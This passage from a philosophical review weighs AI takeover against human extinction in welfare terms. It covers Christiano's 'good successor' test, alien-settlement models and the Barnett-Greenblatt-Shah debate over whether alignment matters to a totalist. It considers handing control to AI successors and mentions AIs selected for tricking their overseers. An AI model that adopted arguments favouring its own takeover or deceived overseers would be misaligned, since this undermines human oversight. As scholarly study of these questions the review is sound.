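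Sotala and Gloor accept that Shulman's argument makes a negative total look unlikely, unless a single power without compassion ensures that nobody creates optimised happiness. Their main reply is that a successful AI takeover might produce such a power. Shulman's weak benevolence could come from any group in a civilisation with many independent groups, but under a single AI it has to come from the AI itself or from someone the AI allows to act on it.

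Humans who stay in control could also cause suffering on this scale, through a ruler's cruelty or through ordinary indifference. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe how an effort to prevent takeover might cause it. In their example, a company builds Emma, a computer emulation based on brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make her safe, the company confines her, watches her and modifies her goals. If Emma is a moral patient, each of these may seriously wrong her, and the company could then copy her many times as cheap labour. Bradley and Saad conclude that we should delay building such systems until we know how to align them without mistreating them. So e(humanity) also depends on how humans treat AIs, and some ways of keeping control would lower it.

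### Successors with better lives

Shiller (2017) argued in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that once we can design artificial creatures whose lives are much better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, we should bring about our own extinction to make room for them.

Shiller assumes that we will be able to make minds like ours in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, and that we can leave out our cruelty, unfulfillable desires and ageing bodies. His main premise is that we should greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if this changes who those generations are. Most people already accept that it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small benefit to ourselves, even though doing so would change which people are born. Shiller thinks it is hard to accept this while denying that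 we have any reason to make the future better. He concludes that our children should be artificial, since land, energy and effort are limited and artificial creatures would get more out of them.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. People would have fewer children, or eventually none, and the last humans would have their artificial successors for company. He claims only that this is "the good and decent thing" for our species to do, not that anyone has a duty to go along with it.

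He also answers several objections. If struggle makes life meaningful, we can design creatures who struggle exactly as much as is good for them. If we hope to perfect ourselves instead, starting from scratch will probably be easier than repairing bodies that weren't designed for repair, and humans would still need farmland. If the world would be less diverse without us, a small number of humans could remain.

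That last concession matters more than Shiller suggests. His argument concerns the resources of one planet, where humans and their successors compete for space. A totalist considering the whole reachable universe can leave humans the entire solar system, which holds only about 10⁻²² of the resources. She might agree that artificial creatures should fill the galaxies and still see almost nothing to gain from human extinction.

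Shiller's argument gives no reason to expect an AI takeover to produce welfare either. His successors are happy because their makers designed them to be, and nothing guarantees that an unaligned AI would be. He allows that readers may treat the argument as proof that one of its premises is false, and he finds it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether we had created a conscious mind. Erler (2024) raises the same worry in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, asking what a future of artificial successors would be worth if they had no experiences.

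### Putting the cases together

Someone who doesn't know which kind of civilisation an AI would build can take an average. Suppose she gives a 50% chance to an empty civilisation worth 0, a 40% chance to a fairly happy one worth 0.1, and a 10% chance to a miserable one worth −0.5. These numbers are invented. The expected value of a takeover is then

0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = −0.01

so takeover ranks just below total extinction. Small changes to her guesses can reverse the order:

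| Change to the example | Expected value of takeover | Compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.01 | Worse |
| The miserable civilisation is worth −0.3 | +0.01 | Better |
| The happy civilisation is worth 0.15 | +0.01 | Better |
| Misery has a 7% chance and emptiness 53% | +0.005 | Better |
| Emptiness has a 90% chance, happiness 8% and misery 2% | −0.002 | Worse |

In the last row, takeover still ranks below extinction even though she has become almost certain that the AI civilisation would be empty. An empty civilisation contributes 0 however likely it is, so it can bring the total closer to 0 but not change its sign. The sign depends on how likely the happy case is relative to the miserable one, and on how good or bad each would be.

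This also makes preventing the worst case a good way to raise the expected value. If the AI's makers could turn every miserable civilisation into an empty one, the expected value would rise from −0.01 to +0.04. Sotala and Gloor think it may be much easier to give an AI goals that avoid causing vast suffering than to teach it everything humans value. They propose giving the AI a simple fallback goal to use if its main one fails certain checks.

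The comparison with human control changes less from row to row. If a future under human control had an expected value of 0.2, it would be far better than the future in every row of the table.

### The probabilities so far

Caviola and Saad have the most direct evidence about what informed people expect. In February and March 2025, they surveyed 67 people about *digital minds*, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The group included 18 digital minds researchers, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Caviola and Saad asked them to count only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare.

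The median participant gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone or something will eventually create one. The median chance of this happening was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who take digital minds seriously, since most participants had some connection to effective altruism, AI safety or similar communities. But they also cite a larger survey of 582 AI researchers, which found a similar median of 70% by 2100.

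The most useful question for the ranking was about net welfare. Participants assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and rated the overall welfare of all digital minds ten years later from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). Among the 52 who answered, the median rating was 5, the mean was 4.4, and 20% expected overall welfare to be negative.

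That is mildly encouraging, but it describes a decade in which companies would probably make most of the digital minds. Some of the reasons for optimism were that people might design the minds to be happy, and that happy ones might sell better. Neither reason would matter much after an AI takeover. Another reason, that digital minds could modify themselves to avoid bad experiences, might still hold if the ruling AI let them. Participants also gave reasons for and against expecting an AI civilisation to contain any conscious beings. AI systems that had disempowered humanity might make themselves conscious out of curiosity, but a superintelligence might have no reason to create digital minds.

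Studies of existing AI systems give widely varying answers. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) assessed the language models of 2024 from several theoretical perspectives, starting each from a one-in-six chance that the models are conscious. The evidence lowered the median probability to 2% on a perspective based on similarity to biological organisms and raised it to 57% on one based on complex cognition. Overall, the probability rose on four perspectives and fell on the rest. These directions are more informative than the medians because the starting figure was largely arbitrary.

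*From cacophony to hierarchy* (September 2026) sorts the indicators of consciousness into five levels, and its estimate of the chance that language models are conscious depends on how much credence each level gets. On an optimistic reading of the evidence, the estimate is 79.3% under one set of credences and 9.9% under another. On a sceptical reading, it is 0.5%.

Asking models whether they have experiences doesn't help much. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) reports a negative finding, but companies have reasons to train their models not to claim experiences. A clear yes would also be hard to trust, because models can imitate the many such claims in human writing.

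Knowing whether today's language models are conscious would still leave most of the ranking undecided. An AI that controlled a galaxy could design new kinds of mind, which might be very different from present models. Most of the welfare might also belong to beings other than the ruling AI. An AI with no experiences could run simulated human brains that have them, or employ workers that suffer. And even if we knew that a model was conscious, we wouldn't know whether its life was good or bad, which determines whether takeover ranks above or below extinction.

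Evidence for a general theory of consciousness would carry over better. If experience requires living tissue, a purely digital civilisation has no experiences, however sophisticated it becomes, and a hedonist should assign it a value of 0. If experience depends on how a system processes information, whatever the system is made of, the ruling AI can create as many conscious minds as are useful for its goals, and their welfare will depend on what it has them do.

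## 2018 to 2022: Christiano's conditions for accepting an unaligned AI, and the alien alternative

In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, asked which unaligned AIs we should trust with the universe. Someone may be able to answer that without knowing what an average AI civilisation would be worth. Christiano worked on making AI do what people want, and he saw a valuable unaligned AI as a plan B. He guessed that AIs flourishing on their own terms could recover 25% of the value we lose by building unaligned AI, though he thought more reflection might move the figure to 0% or above 90%.

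He set a much higher bar for what he called a *good successor*. You must prefer giving that AI control of the world to a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction scores 0, the AI passes when

e(AI) > 0.9 × e(aligned AI)

An AI that creates a quarter of the value an aligned one would is far better than extinction but fails this test badly. A totalist would accept up to a 75% chance of extinction if the aligned AI were otherwise guaranteed.

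### Children and corporations

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano uses "aligned" narrowly, calling an AI aligned with someone if it is trying to do what that person wants. The definition concerns motives, not results, so an assistant who thinks you like apples and buys you some is aligned with you even if you prefer oranges. But an AI that fills galaxies with happy people because it likes happy people, whatever its makers want, is unaligned.

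So the definition allows for unaligned AIs that do a lot of good, but Christiano doubted that we would get one by default. He wrote that many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do, a remark that *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* later took up. He thought this feeling came from comparing AIs to children, and that comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. Our automated children might spread through the universe making their own strange kind of art, or an automated PepsiCo might do so maximising profit, or some garbled remnant of profit that no longer serves any purpose.

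Christiano worried that companies would soon be able to make AIs that are very good at seeming sympathetic. A PepsiCo-like AI might seem more human than humans do, and anyone who doubted it would look like a moral monster. He acknowledged the opposite risk, that people will mistreat AIs that deserve sympathy. But caring about an AI's welfare doesn't commit you to being happy with whatever it does. An AI can be a moral patient even if nothing it wants is valuable, and he thought its preferences mattered far more for the long-run future than its experiences. He also doubted that an AI would create much valuable experience by accident, since nobody would be optimising for it.

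A hedonist can accept nearly all of this, but a preference utilitarian may object that the automated PepsiCo really wants its profits.

### Trading places with strangers

Christiano also rejected the opposite view, which he often met among alignment researchers, that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. He started from the golden rule, saying he would hesitate to let the people of Earth ruin the people of Alpha Centauri for much the same reasons that he wouldn't want one country to ruin another. If aligning AI is hard, an unaligned AI may be in a similar position to the people of Alpha Centauri, except that we got here first and can decide whether it ever exists. He suggested that a good cosmic citizen might hand over control rather than risk extinction. He would have found this extremely compelling if the AI came from the same distribution of possible civilisations as we do, so that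 only luck decided which of us built the other. But he was unsure, because real AIs almost certainly differ from us.

A totalist gives no weight to fairness between an AI and its builders, but she could still care about the result if many civilisations reason alike. Suppose that a thousand civilisations each face a 10% chance of destroying themselves while trying to build an aligned AI. If they all try, about 900 futures go well, whereas all thousand go well if each instead hands its world to an equally good civilisation that doesn't face that danger.

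Christiano described a way to arrange this, though he called it implausible and, later in the essay, completely insane. The builders simulate Earth, restarting as often as necessary, until an intelligent species evolves and develops a civilisation. When that civilisation is slightly less advanced than ours, the builders show its members the real world and give them control of it. Because they live in computers, they might think a thousand times faster than we do, and an ecological disaster couldn't kill them. They would also find it easier to align their own AI, since it wouldn't think so much faster than they did.

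Less generous civilisations could exploit the arrangement by keeping their own planet and accepting someone else's as well. Christiano therefore proposed that the builders test whether the simulated people, who believe they evolved naturally, would hand control to a simulated civilisation rather than risk extinction, and release only those who would. If one civilisation in ten passes, the search takes ten times as much work, but the builders could reduce this by simulating only individuals and groups as they make the relevant decisions. He thought a population of 100,000 might be enough for humans.

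It is hard to say exactly what the candidates must do to pass. A civilisation that would give its world to anyone is a bad choice, so a good candidate has to test its own candidates, who must test theirs, and so on. Readers also pointed out that a civilisation can perfectly simulate only civilisations with less computing power than its own. If the builders relied on perfect simulations, control would pass to smaller and smaller civilisations. To avoid this, they would have to predict behaviour that they couldn't simulate in full. The aliens might also guess that they were being tested and change their behaviour to pass.

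Christiano thought the argument should appeal even to people who count only the effects their choices cause, because they can't be sure that they are among the builders. If they are, they may lose by creating and releasing aliens, but if they are in somebody else's simulation, their willingness to do it could get them released.

For a totalist, the test is at best a rough guide to e(AI). A civilisation could keep every bargain with its neighbours and still use miserable workers throughout its own galaxies. The totalist would also have to count the suffering in the discarded simulations, though the histories of even a great many planets are small compared with what the winners do with galaxies.

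### Is a good successor simply aligned?

One reader objected that if you give the universe to simulated aliens because you expect them to be nice, you are hoping that their values roughly match yours, which would make them aligned. But under Christiano's definition, an aligned AI is trying to do what we want. Aliens who care about happy lives aren't doing that, because they would keep pursuing happy lives even if we changed our minds. The reader agreed that this cleared up the confusion, but still held that an AI's moral worth depends on what it does.

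A totalist would say the same. Alignment matters to her because she doesn't yet fully know what makes life go well. With an aligned AI, people can keep thinking about that question and change course, whereas handing over to a good successor is a single decision based on what they know at the time. For this reason, Christiano would still strongly prefer alignment even if we knew how to build an unaligned AI that was probably good. In 2026, other writers returned to the idea of a deliberate transfer.

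### If somebody else would use the stars

Christiano's gamble assumes that extinction is the bad result. Another reader pointed out that aliens might live in our part of the universe if nothing from Earth occupied it. If their lives would be good, total extinction no longer scores 0, and an expanding AI with no moral value is much worse than a nuclear war that kills us all, because the war leaves room for the aliens.

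Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, put this into a formula:

value of human extinction = p × value of settlement by others

Here p is the probability that another civilisation eventually settles space, and they lower it if latecomers would get less of it. They expect other civilisations to have a worse ratio of good to bad than ours, and less of both, because aliens would often care about things that we find neutral. Suppose that a human future would contain 0.6 of good and 0.2 of bad, for a net value of 0.4. A civilisation with half that ratio, and half the combined amount of good and bad, would produce 0.24 of good and 0.16 of bad, for a net value of 0.08. At a third of the human ratio, the net value is 0. Below that it is negative, so human extinction is worse than an empty universe.

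Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the worse ratio because what we would value after long reflection probably depends on human culture and brains. This reason is weaker for a totalist, who has to ask whether humans are unusually likely to produce welfare.

The other civilisation could come from Earth. Most disasters that killed every human would leave some animals alive, with hundreds of millions of years to evolve into a technological species. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make an exception for misaligned AI, which might leave nothing alive. An AI that stayed in charge could also presumably stop any rival from evolving. Intelligent life might therefore evolve again on Earth after a pandemic that killed everyone, but probably not after an AI takeover.

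The chance that a second attempt succeeds depends on what survives and how hard the remaining steps are. If apes survive, and going from apes to a civilisation takes 100 million years on average, a new civilisation is almost certain to arise in the billion or so years that Earth will remain habitable. But that step may have been a fluke. If it takes 54 billion years on average, ten times as long as Earth can support life in total, the chance is about 2%. If only microbes survive, evolution has to repeat many more steps.

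### Aliens who may already be on their way

Aliens might also settle the region, even though we see none now. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that the sky could look empty to us even if expanding civilisations already controlled almost half the universe.

In their model, these civilisations spread at a constant speed until they meet one another, and visibly change the space they occupy. The model has three parameters. One is how often such civilisations arise, which they estimate by treating our own date as a typical starting date. Another is the number of *hard steps*, evolutionary changes that would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. If life has to pass n of them, the chance that it has done so by time t is proportional to tⁿ. They take n = 6 as a middle estimate and consider anything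 from 3 to 12 plausible.

The remaining number is the speed at which the aliens expand, which Hanson and colleagues infer is more than half the speed of light. If aliens spread slowly, most observers should see huge alien regions in the sky, and we see none. Aliens spreading at close to the speed of light would become visible only shortly before they arrived, so nearly all observers they hadn't yet reached would see nothing.

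Hanson and colleagues believe in such aliens because we seem to be early. Some small stars last thousands of times longer than the Sun, and hard steps are more likely to be completed where there is a lot of time. By their calculation, more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and planets stay habitable for less than 50 billion years. Expanding civilisations would explain our early date by setting a deadline, because once they have filled the universe, no new civilisation can arise in unoccupied space. Planets around small stars may instead be bad places for life, which would also explain our early date, but Hanson and colleagues think this assumes that advanced life can arise only in ways much like our own.

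They estimate that each civilisation eventually controls between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants would meet another one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. If we left no descendants, those neighbours could keep expanding and reach Earth in roughly twice that time. Most stars would still be burning then, since 95% of stars outlast the Sun.

### The break-even point

Let f be the fraction of an AI's resources that aliens would reach if the AI weren't there. Suppose that the AI would achieve 0.2 per unit and the aliens 0.7. Both values are invented. A takeover then scores 0.2 and total extinction scores 0.7 × f, so takeover is better only if

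f < 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.29

If Hanson and colleagues are right, f is close to 1, and extinction ranks above takeover unless the AI would use the resources about as well as the aliens would. The answer changes a lot with the value of the aliens:

| Aliens' value per unit | An AI worth 0.2 beats extinction | An AI worth 0 beats extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | If f is below 0.29 | Never |
| 0.45 | If f is below 0.44 | Never |
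| 0.2 | If f is below 1 | Never |
| 0 | Always | Never (they tie) |
| −0.3 | Always | If f is above 0 |

In the bottom row, an AI that feels nothing and creates nothing of value is better than extinction, because it keeps miserable aliens out.

A score of 0.7 is generous to the aliens. Among the arguments collected in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* is that humans are unusually compassionate compared with other animals on Earth, which suggests that a typical alien species would do worse than we would. On the other side, any species that gets as far as settling space must be able to cooperate, and humans have a record of genocide and factory farming. We have only ourselves to generalise from. (Ryan Greenblatt later gave his own percentages for aliens and AIs.)

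The aliens may also have lost control to their own AIs. If half of them have, and their AIs are worth 0.2 like ours, the average falls from 0.7 to 0.45, so the table includes that figure. The more common someone expects AI takeover to be, the less they should value the alien alternative.

The example also depends on how far apart civilisations are. MacAskill wrote in 2023 that one could reasonably put a 90% chance on aliens settling the systems that we would otherwise settle. Ord replied that he thought we were more likely to be alone in the region we can affect. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could expand without producing anything we would notice. If so, the lack of visible expansion is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding.

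Averaging f across these possibilities would be a mistake, because much less is at stake in a crowded universe. An AI from Earth would get at most 30 million galaxies there before meeting its neighbours, about 0.15% of the 20 billion within reach. Suppose that f is 1 in a crowded universe and 0 if we are alone. In the crowded case, extinction is better by 0.5 per unit, but on only 0.15% of the resources, for a total of 0.00075. If we are alone, takeover is better by 0.2 per unit on all of the resources. With these numbers, a totalist would have to be more than 99.6% sure that the universe is crowded to rank extinction above takeover.

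*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* gives the crowded case more weight by using evidential decision theory, which rates an act by what it is evidence for as well as by what it causes. If the universe is large enough to contain exact copies of a decision-maker, a crowded universe contains more of them, and they all make the same decision she does. The combined effects of those decisions could make up for the small share at stake in each place.

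If aliens would take most of the resources anyway and use them about as well as we would, preventing human extinction gains little in the long run, while stopping a bad AI from spreading gains a lot. The same post suggests giving early AI systems an active desire not to settle space, which people could remove later if the systems remained correctable. A misaligned AI that stayed in the solar system would leave the aliens almost as much as human extinction would, and humans might survive.

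## From 2023: The dispute over how much value AI control would lose

Bostrom's argument of 2003 tells a total utilitarian to accept almost any delay that makes extinction less likely. In April 2024 Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and the risks of AI, argued that this reasoning suits asteroids and doesn't carry over to AI. An asteroid that kills everyone leaves the stars unused. An AI that kills everyone will probably go on to use them, so a totalist loses only the difference between the two civilisations:

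loss per unit of resources = e(humanity) − e(AI)

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett concluded that nobody had given a good reason to think this difference is large, or even positive. He wrote that, for a totalist, the value of alignment work is very uncertain and plausibly close to neutral. He still supports such work, because AIs that share our preferences would keep living people alive and make them much richer. But on his view the case for alignment rests mainly on the benefits to those people, and a long delay would deprive many of them of the medicine that AI could bring.

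### Why alignment might make no difference

Aligning an AI changes what it wants, but a preference utilitarian cares only about whether preferences are satisfied, and the AI will probably get what it wants either way. A total utilitarian therefore needs a further premise to show that alignment matters. Barnett considered two: aligned AIs might be more likely to be conscious, or more likely to want to create other conscious beings.

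He found the first unconvincing. Unaligned and aligned AIs would learn from much the same data, and he suspected that consciousness arises fairly easily in sophisticated minds. Humans and octopuses both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. An odd goal needn't prevent happiness either. Someone who craves a luxury watch enjoys getting one, and a conscious AI might enjoy making paperclips just as much.

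The second premise seemed better to Barnett, since some humans are total utilitarians and AIs with human preferences would presumably include a few who want to fill the universe with happy beings. But few people are total utilitarians. Apart from having children, people mostly create conscious beings to use them, as farmers do with livestock. Many would rather keep a wilderness than build a data centre there, even one that held immense numbers of happy minds. No country with a falling birth rate has tried the drastic measures that a strict total utilitarian might recommend. An AI without these scruples could produce more welfare than we would. Barnett also expected AIs to pick up human moral concepts from human writing, whatever else they came to want, so he considered the AI that cares only about paperclips a caricature.

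He also expected people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. The number of conscious AIs in the economy would then depend on whether conscious workers are cheaper than unconscious ones, which should be about the same whether humans or AIs are in charge. An aligned future might even contain less welfare, if it made a small human population extremely rich while an unaligned one supported a much larger population of poorer AIs.

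One reader thought that Barnett and his critics were picturing different things. Many people who fear AI think of intelligence as the ability to optimise for a goal, and of joy or friendship as things that humans happen to optimise for. For them, the example of octopuses is weak evidence, because nothing shows that consciousness belongs to the part of a mind that optimises. The reader mostly agreed with Barnett but shared Sotala and Gloor's worry about suffering workers, since AIs would probably spend far more time producing than consuming.

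Barnett's points give a totalist reason to lower e(humanity). They are weaker evidence about the size of the gap, which also depends on how often each kind of civilisation would set out to create welfare.

### Welfare on purpose and welfare by accident

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on reducing the risk of AI takeover and warned that this might bias him, replied that Barnett had focused on the wrong source of value. Greenblatt expected nearly all value to come from people who deliberately try to create it. An economy contains whatever experiences happen to be useful for work, so a computer built to hold the best possible lives might contain enormously more welfare for the same energy, as Shulman's hedonium would.

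Let s be the share of resources that a civilisation devotes to creating welfare as efficiently as possible, and let d be the welfare per unit that arises from everything else. Then

e = s + (1 − s) × d

As an invented example, suppose humans would devote 1% of their resources to welfare, AIs would devote none, and d is 0.001. Human control then scores about 0.011 and AI control 0.001, so human control is about eleven times as good, even though humans would spend 99% of their resources on other things.

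Greenblatt thought the human share could be well above the share of utilitarians alive today, because people may live extremely long lives, become much smarter and take advice from beings smarter still. He expected human preferences to change far more in the next ten million years than they had in the last two thousand. He also described how a minority might end up with most of the computing power. If 10% of wealth belongs to people who want to create good lives and 90% to people who want status, the status-seekers may bid up the price of land on Earth or of the prettiest stars but care little about computation, which the others can then buy cheaply.

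Barnett answered that selfish happiness counts too. An AI that gives itself an intensely good experience raises the total by as much as an altruist who creates somebody else to have it. In the formula, d might therefore be high. At d = 0.3, the gap almost disappears, with humans scoring 0.307 and AIs scoring 0.3.

Greenblatt replied that there are only about 10¹⁰ humans, so if each wants bliss for themselves and nobody wants to create other beings, most of the universe will produce very little value. He also guessed that current training methods would give AIs preferences about outcomes in the world and no particular interest in their own experiences. Barnett didn't accept that spending on altruism would outweigh ordinary consumption, and the exchange ended without agreement.

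The small number of humans is a strong objection to relying on selfish happiness, but it lowers the value of a selfish human future as well as a selfish AI one. Barnett's side of the argument depends on AIs that multiply or turn vast resources into their own pleasure. Some AIs might do this, but selfishness alone doesn't make it likely.

A civilisation that wants to create happiness may still do it badly. Greenblatt thought that if two civilisations both tried to maximise good experiences, one could easily judge the other's results to be a hundred times less valuable than its own for the same amount of computation. A hedonist who believes there is a fact about how good an experience is would conclude that at least one civilisation was making an enormous mistake.

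### Shah's million values

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, found it "pretty wild" to expect AIs with unknown values to serve total utilitarianism better than humans would, since we know that some humans are total utilitarians. He offered a toy model in which he granted several of Barnett's premises.

Imagine a million different values that someone could hold using humanity's moral concepts, with utilitarianism as one of them. Humans hold a random sample of a thousand values, all with equal weight, and we know that utilitarianism is in the sample. An aligned AI therefore gives utilitarianism a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds its own random sample of S values. The chance that utilitarianism is among them is S/1,000,000, and if it is, its weight is 1/S. The expected weight is

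(S / 1,000,000) × (1 / S) = 1 / 1,000,000

S cancels out, so the result is the same whether the AI values one thing or a hundred thousand. On average, an aligned AI gives utilitarianism a thousand times as much weight as an unaligned one does.

The factor of a thousand comes entirely from the numbers Shah picked. He offered the model to show that, other things being equal, drawing a new set of values at random looks bad to anyone who holds one of the values people have now. The model assumes that the AI's values are drawn independently of ours, that every value is equally likely, and that the other 999 human values produce nothing a utilitarian cares about.

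Relaxing the first of these assumptions changes the result a great deal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI simply inherits the human mixture from its training data, and a 90% chance that it draws at random. Its expected weight on utilitarianism is then

0.1 × 1/1,000 + 0.9 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1/10,000

and the thousandfold gap shrinks to about tenfold. Relaxing the last assumption can nearly close it. If every other value produces 0.1 of welfare per unit as a by-product, the aligned future scores about 0.1009 and the unaligned one about 0.1000. This is the dispute about d again. Shah said as much himself, describing Greenblatt's claim about deliberate welfare as the rebuttal to people who expect most value to arise in passing.

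Barnett rejected the remaining assumption, that utilitarianism is no more likely to arise than any other value. He suggested that many civilisations might build pyramids because a pyramid is a simple shape. Conscious AIs might likewise arrive at "create lots of good experiences" because it is a simple goal. He thought this was easier to believe because few humans are utilitarians, so AIs could match humanity even if few of them were.

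Shah doubted that simplicity explains why anyone is a utilitarian. He thought it mattered that humans feel pleasure and pain and sympathise with others who do, whereas AIs may not. In the usual training method, an algorithm measures how well the network did and then adjusts it from outside, and the network never receives that measurement as an input while it is thinking. Animals have to learn and think with the same brain, and pleasure and pain may have evolved to solve that problem. Shah gave perhaps a 20% chance that something like this is right, a figure he called very made-up.

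Barnett replied that people on the autism spectrum seem more often to be explicit utilitarians, even though psychologists describe them as sharing other people's emotions less. Shah thought this pattern was weak evidence about minds that might have no emotional empathy, since nearly all humans have some. Shah's argument is stronger, since Barnett's evidence was anecdotal. But Shah's explanation of why humans hold utilitarian views is a guess, and most humans don't hold those views.

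Barnett and Shah turned out to have different AIs in mind. By "unaligned", Barnett meant any AI that doesn't fully share the preferences of its makers or users, just as employees don't fully share their employer's. He assumed that companies would still train such AIs to be kind and useful. Shah thought this sounded like a world in which alignment had gone rather well. A totalist comparing catastrophes needs to know how much value AIs would create after seizing control, and the AIs Barnett described may never try to seize it.

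### Would our grandchildren be any better?

Barnett also asked Shah whether he felt the same way about ordinary generational change, since everyone now in charge will die and be replaced by people with somewhat different values. He argued that utilitarianism may be fragile, because it hardly existed as a movement five hundred or a thousand years ago, and that anyone alarmed by new values replacing current ones should be nearly as alarmed by each new human generation.

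Shah agreed it would be bad if our descendants came to think glory lay in war and enslaving their foes. He worried less about our descendants than about AIs because he shares much more background with our descendants. Some values can suit almost any human culture without being innate, and those values may not suit a culture of AIs. He also thought people might soon be able to shape their successors' values more deliberately.

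Barnett then distinguished the values people hold now from an impartial concern for everyone's welfare. Genetic engineering or the arrival of conscious aliens through a portal could change prevailing values beyond recognition without making the world worse from an impartial view. That is correct, and a totalist has to judge AIs from the impartial view. But the history of utilitarianism doesn't support either side very firmly. It shows that the idea can be missing from whole civilisations, as Barnett argued, but also that humans developed it from traditions that lacked it, and we have no such record for AIs. Human generations also replace one another gradually, so each can argue with the one before, whereas an AI takeover might happen only once.

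### The percentages

Greenblatt and Barnett had already exchanged numbers in 2023.

| Outcome | Greenblatt | Barnett |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep control, or AI built now is aligned | 100% | 100% |
| Aligned AI, built in a century | No figure | 50% |
| Unaligned AI, built now | 10 to 30%, if it takes over | 15% |
| Unaligned AI, built in a century | No figure | 25% |
| Aliens control the universe | 50 to 90% | No figure |

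Their figures for unaligned AI are similar but measure different things. Barnett takes off half the value for a century's delay even if the AI is aligned. A pure totalist could not do that, because if a settled civilisation lasts a billion years, a century's delay loses one ten-millionth of the total, and the second row should read 99.99999%. Barnett explained that he cares especially about people who exist now, their relationships and their present values, much of which will be gone in a hundred years. His 15% presumably includes what those people would lose under unaligned AI, so it doesn't contradict his claim the following year that a totalist should be roughly neutral.

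Greenblatt's numbers aren't purely totalist either. He wanted to know how much he would value each future after thinking about it for a very long time. He wasn't certain that he would end up a utilitarian, though he thought a view close to utilitarianism was plausible. In 2024 he guessed that a future left to other humans would be 5 to 20 times less valuable than one guided by his own considered values, and that a future left to unaligned AIs would be 20 to 100 times less valuable. Comparing the two low figures with each other, and the two high figures with each other, puts AI control at 20 to 25% of the value of human control, which fits his earlier range. Other pairings give anything from 5% to 100%.

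Barnett found it bizarre that aliens should score so much higher than AIs, since AIs learn from our data and people will try hard to align them, and neither is true of aliens. Greenblatt replied by describing how a dangerous AI might come about. Developers train it to predict text, much of it low-quality, for the equivalent of 100 million years, then repeatedly select the versions that get the best results, including versions that get them by tricking their overseers. Aliens, by contrast, would be evolved creatures in much the same position as us, and he thought we should be fairly content to trade places with them. He felt similarly about dogs, if somebody made them as intelligent as humans while keeping whatever is essential to a dog.

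This is close to Christiano's golden rule, and a totalist can infer little from it about how much welfare the aliens would produce. She would want to know whether the aliens are kind, and whether selecting an AI for results makes it less kind. Barnett pointed out that evolution and culture also reward deception, and that humans often misrepresent what they would do with power.

Barnett and Greenblatt both acknowledged that all of these figures are guesses. Barnett hadn't thought much about his exact numbers. Greenblatt said his confidence was low and that he had spent about one working day on the question. He estimated that people whose judgement he would trust had spent less than three working years on it in total.

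### Keeping the option to hand over later

One of the first people to reply to Barnett's 2024 post accepted that alignment might be neutral in itself but still defended it. They argued that if humans stay in control, they can hand the universe over to AIs later if they discover that AIs are moral patients who would make excellent use of it, but they can't take it back once an unaligned AI has control.

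Suppose that human control would be worth 0.2, and that AI control has an even chance of being worth 0.5 or nothing. Handing over now has an expected value of 0.25, slightly better than keeping control for good. But if humans wait, find out which kind of AI they have and hand over only to the good kind, the expected value is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35

This assumes that they would act on what they learned. If the probability that they do is k, the value of waiting falls to 0.2 + 0.15k, so waiting beats handing over now only if k is above one third.

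Barnett's objection was in effect about k. Keeping the option open for humanity is useful to a totalist only if humanity would choose roughly as she would, and he saw no reason to trust humans in particular. He also did not regard delay as neutral, because the present generation will die and be replaced by someone in any case. Greenblatt agreed that the argument depends on people making reasonable choices but was more hopeful that they would, especially with smarter advisers and a great deal of time. He added that someone as pessimistic about human spending as Barnett appeared to be should campaign for humanity to give most of its resources to a carefully designed AI successor, since either default would waste so much.

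AIs might also reflect and improve. Barnett asked why anyone who is happy to leave moral questions to future humans shouldn't leave them to AIs as well. Greenblatt would have accepted that if he expected the AIs to reach the same conclusions, but he expected them to agree with him less than thoughtful humans would. A totalist would judge the AIs' reflection by whether it led them to create welfare, regardless of whom they agreed with.

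The argument has some force even for a totalist with a low opinion of humans. She need only believe that humans have a moderate chance of recognising a much better successor and making way for it, and that an AI indifferent to welfare has almost none. The option to hand over to a successor is worth less if humans are likely to lose control before they can use it, or if they make their present values permanent. The argument also doesn't support keeping humans in charge for ever.

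### If most humans would fail too

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about AI takeover, argued that human value is fragile. If a powerful AI's values lacked one important part of ours, such as our dislike of boredom, it might fill the universe with a single delightful experience repeated endlessly, which he would consider worthless. In a 2024 essay, *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked what this implies about other humans.

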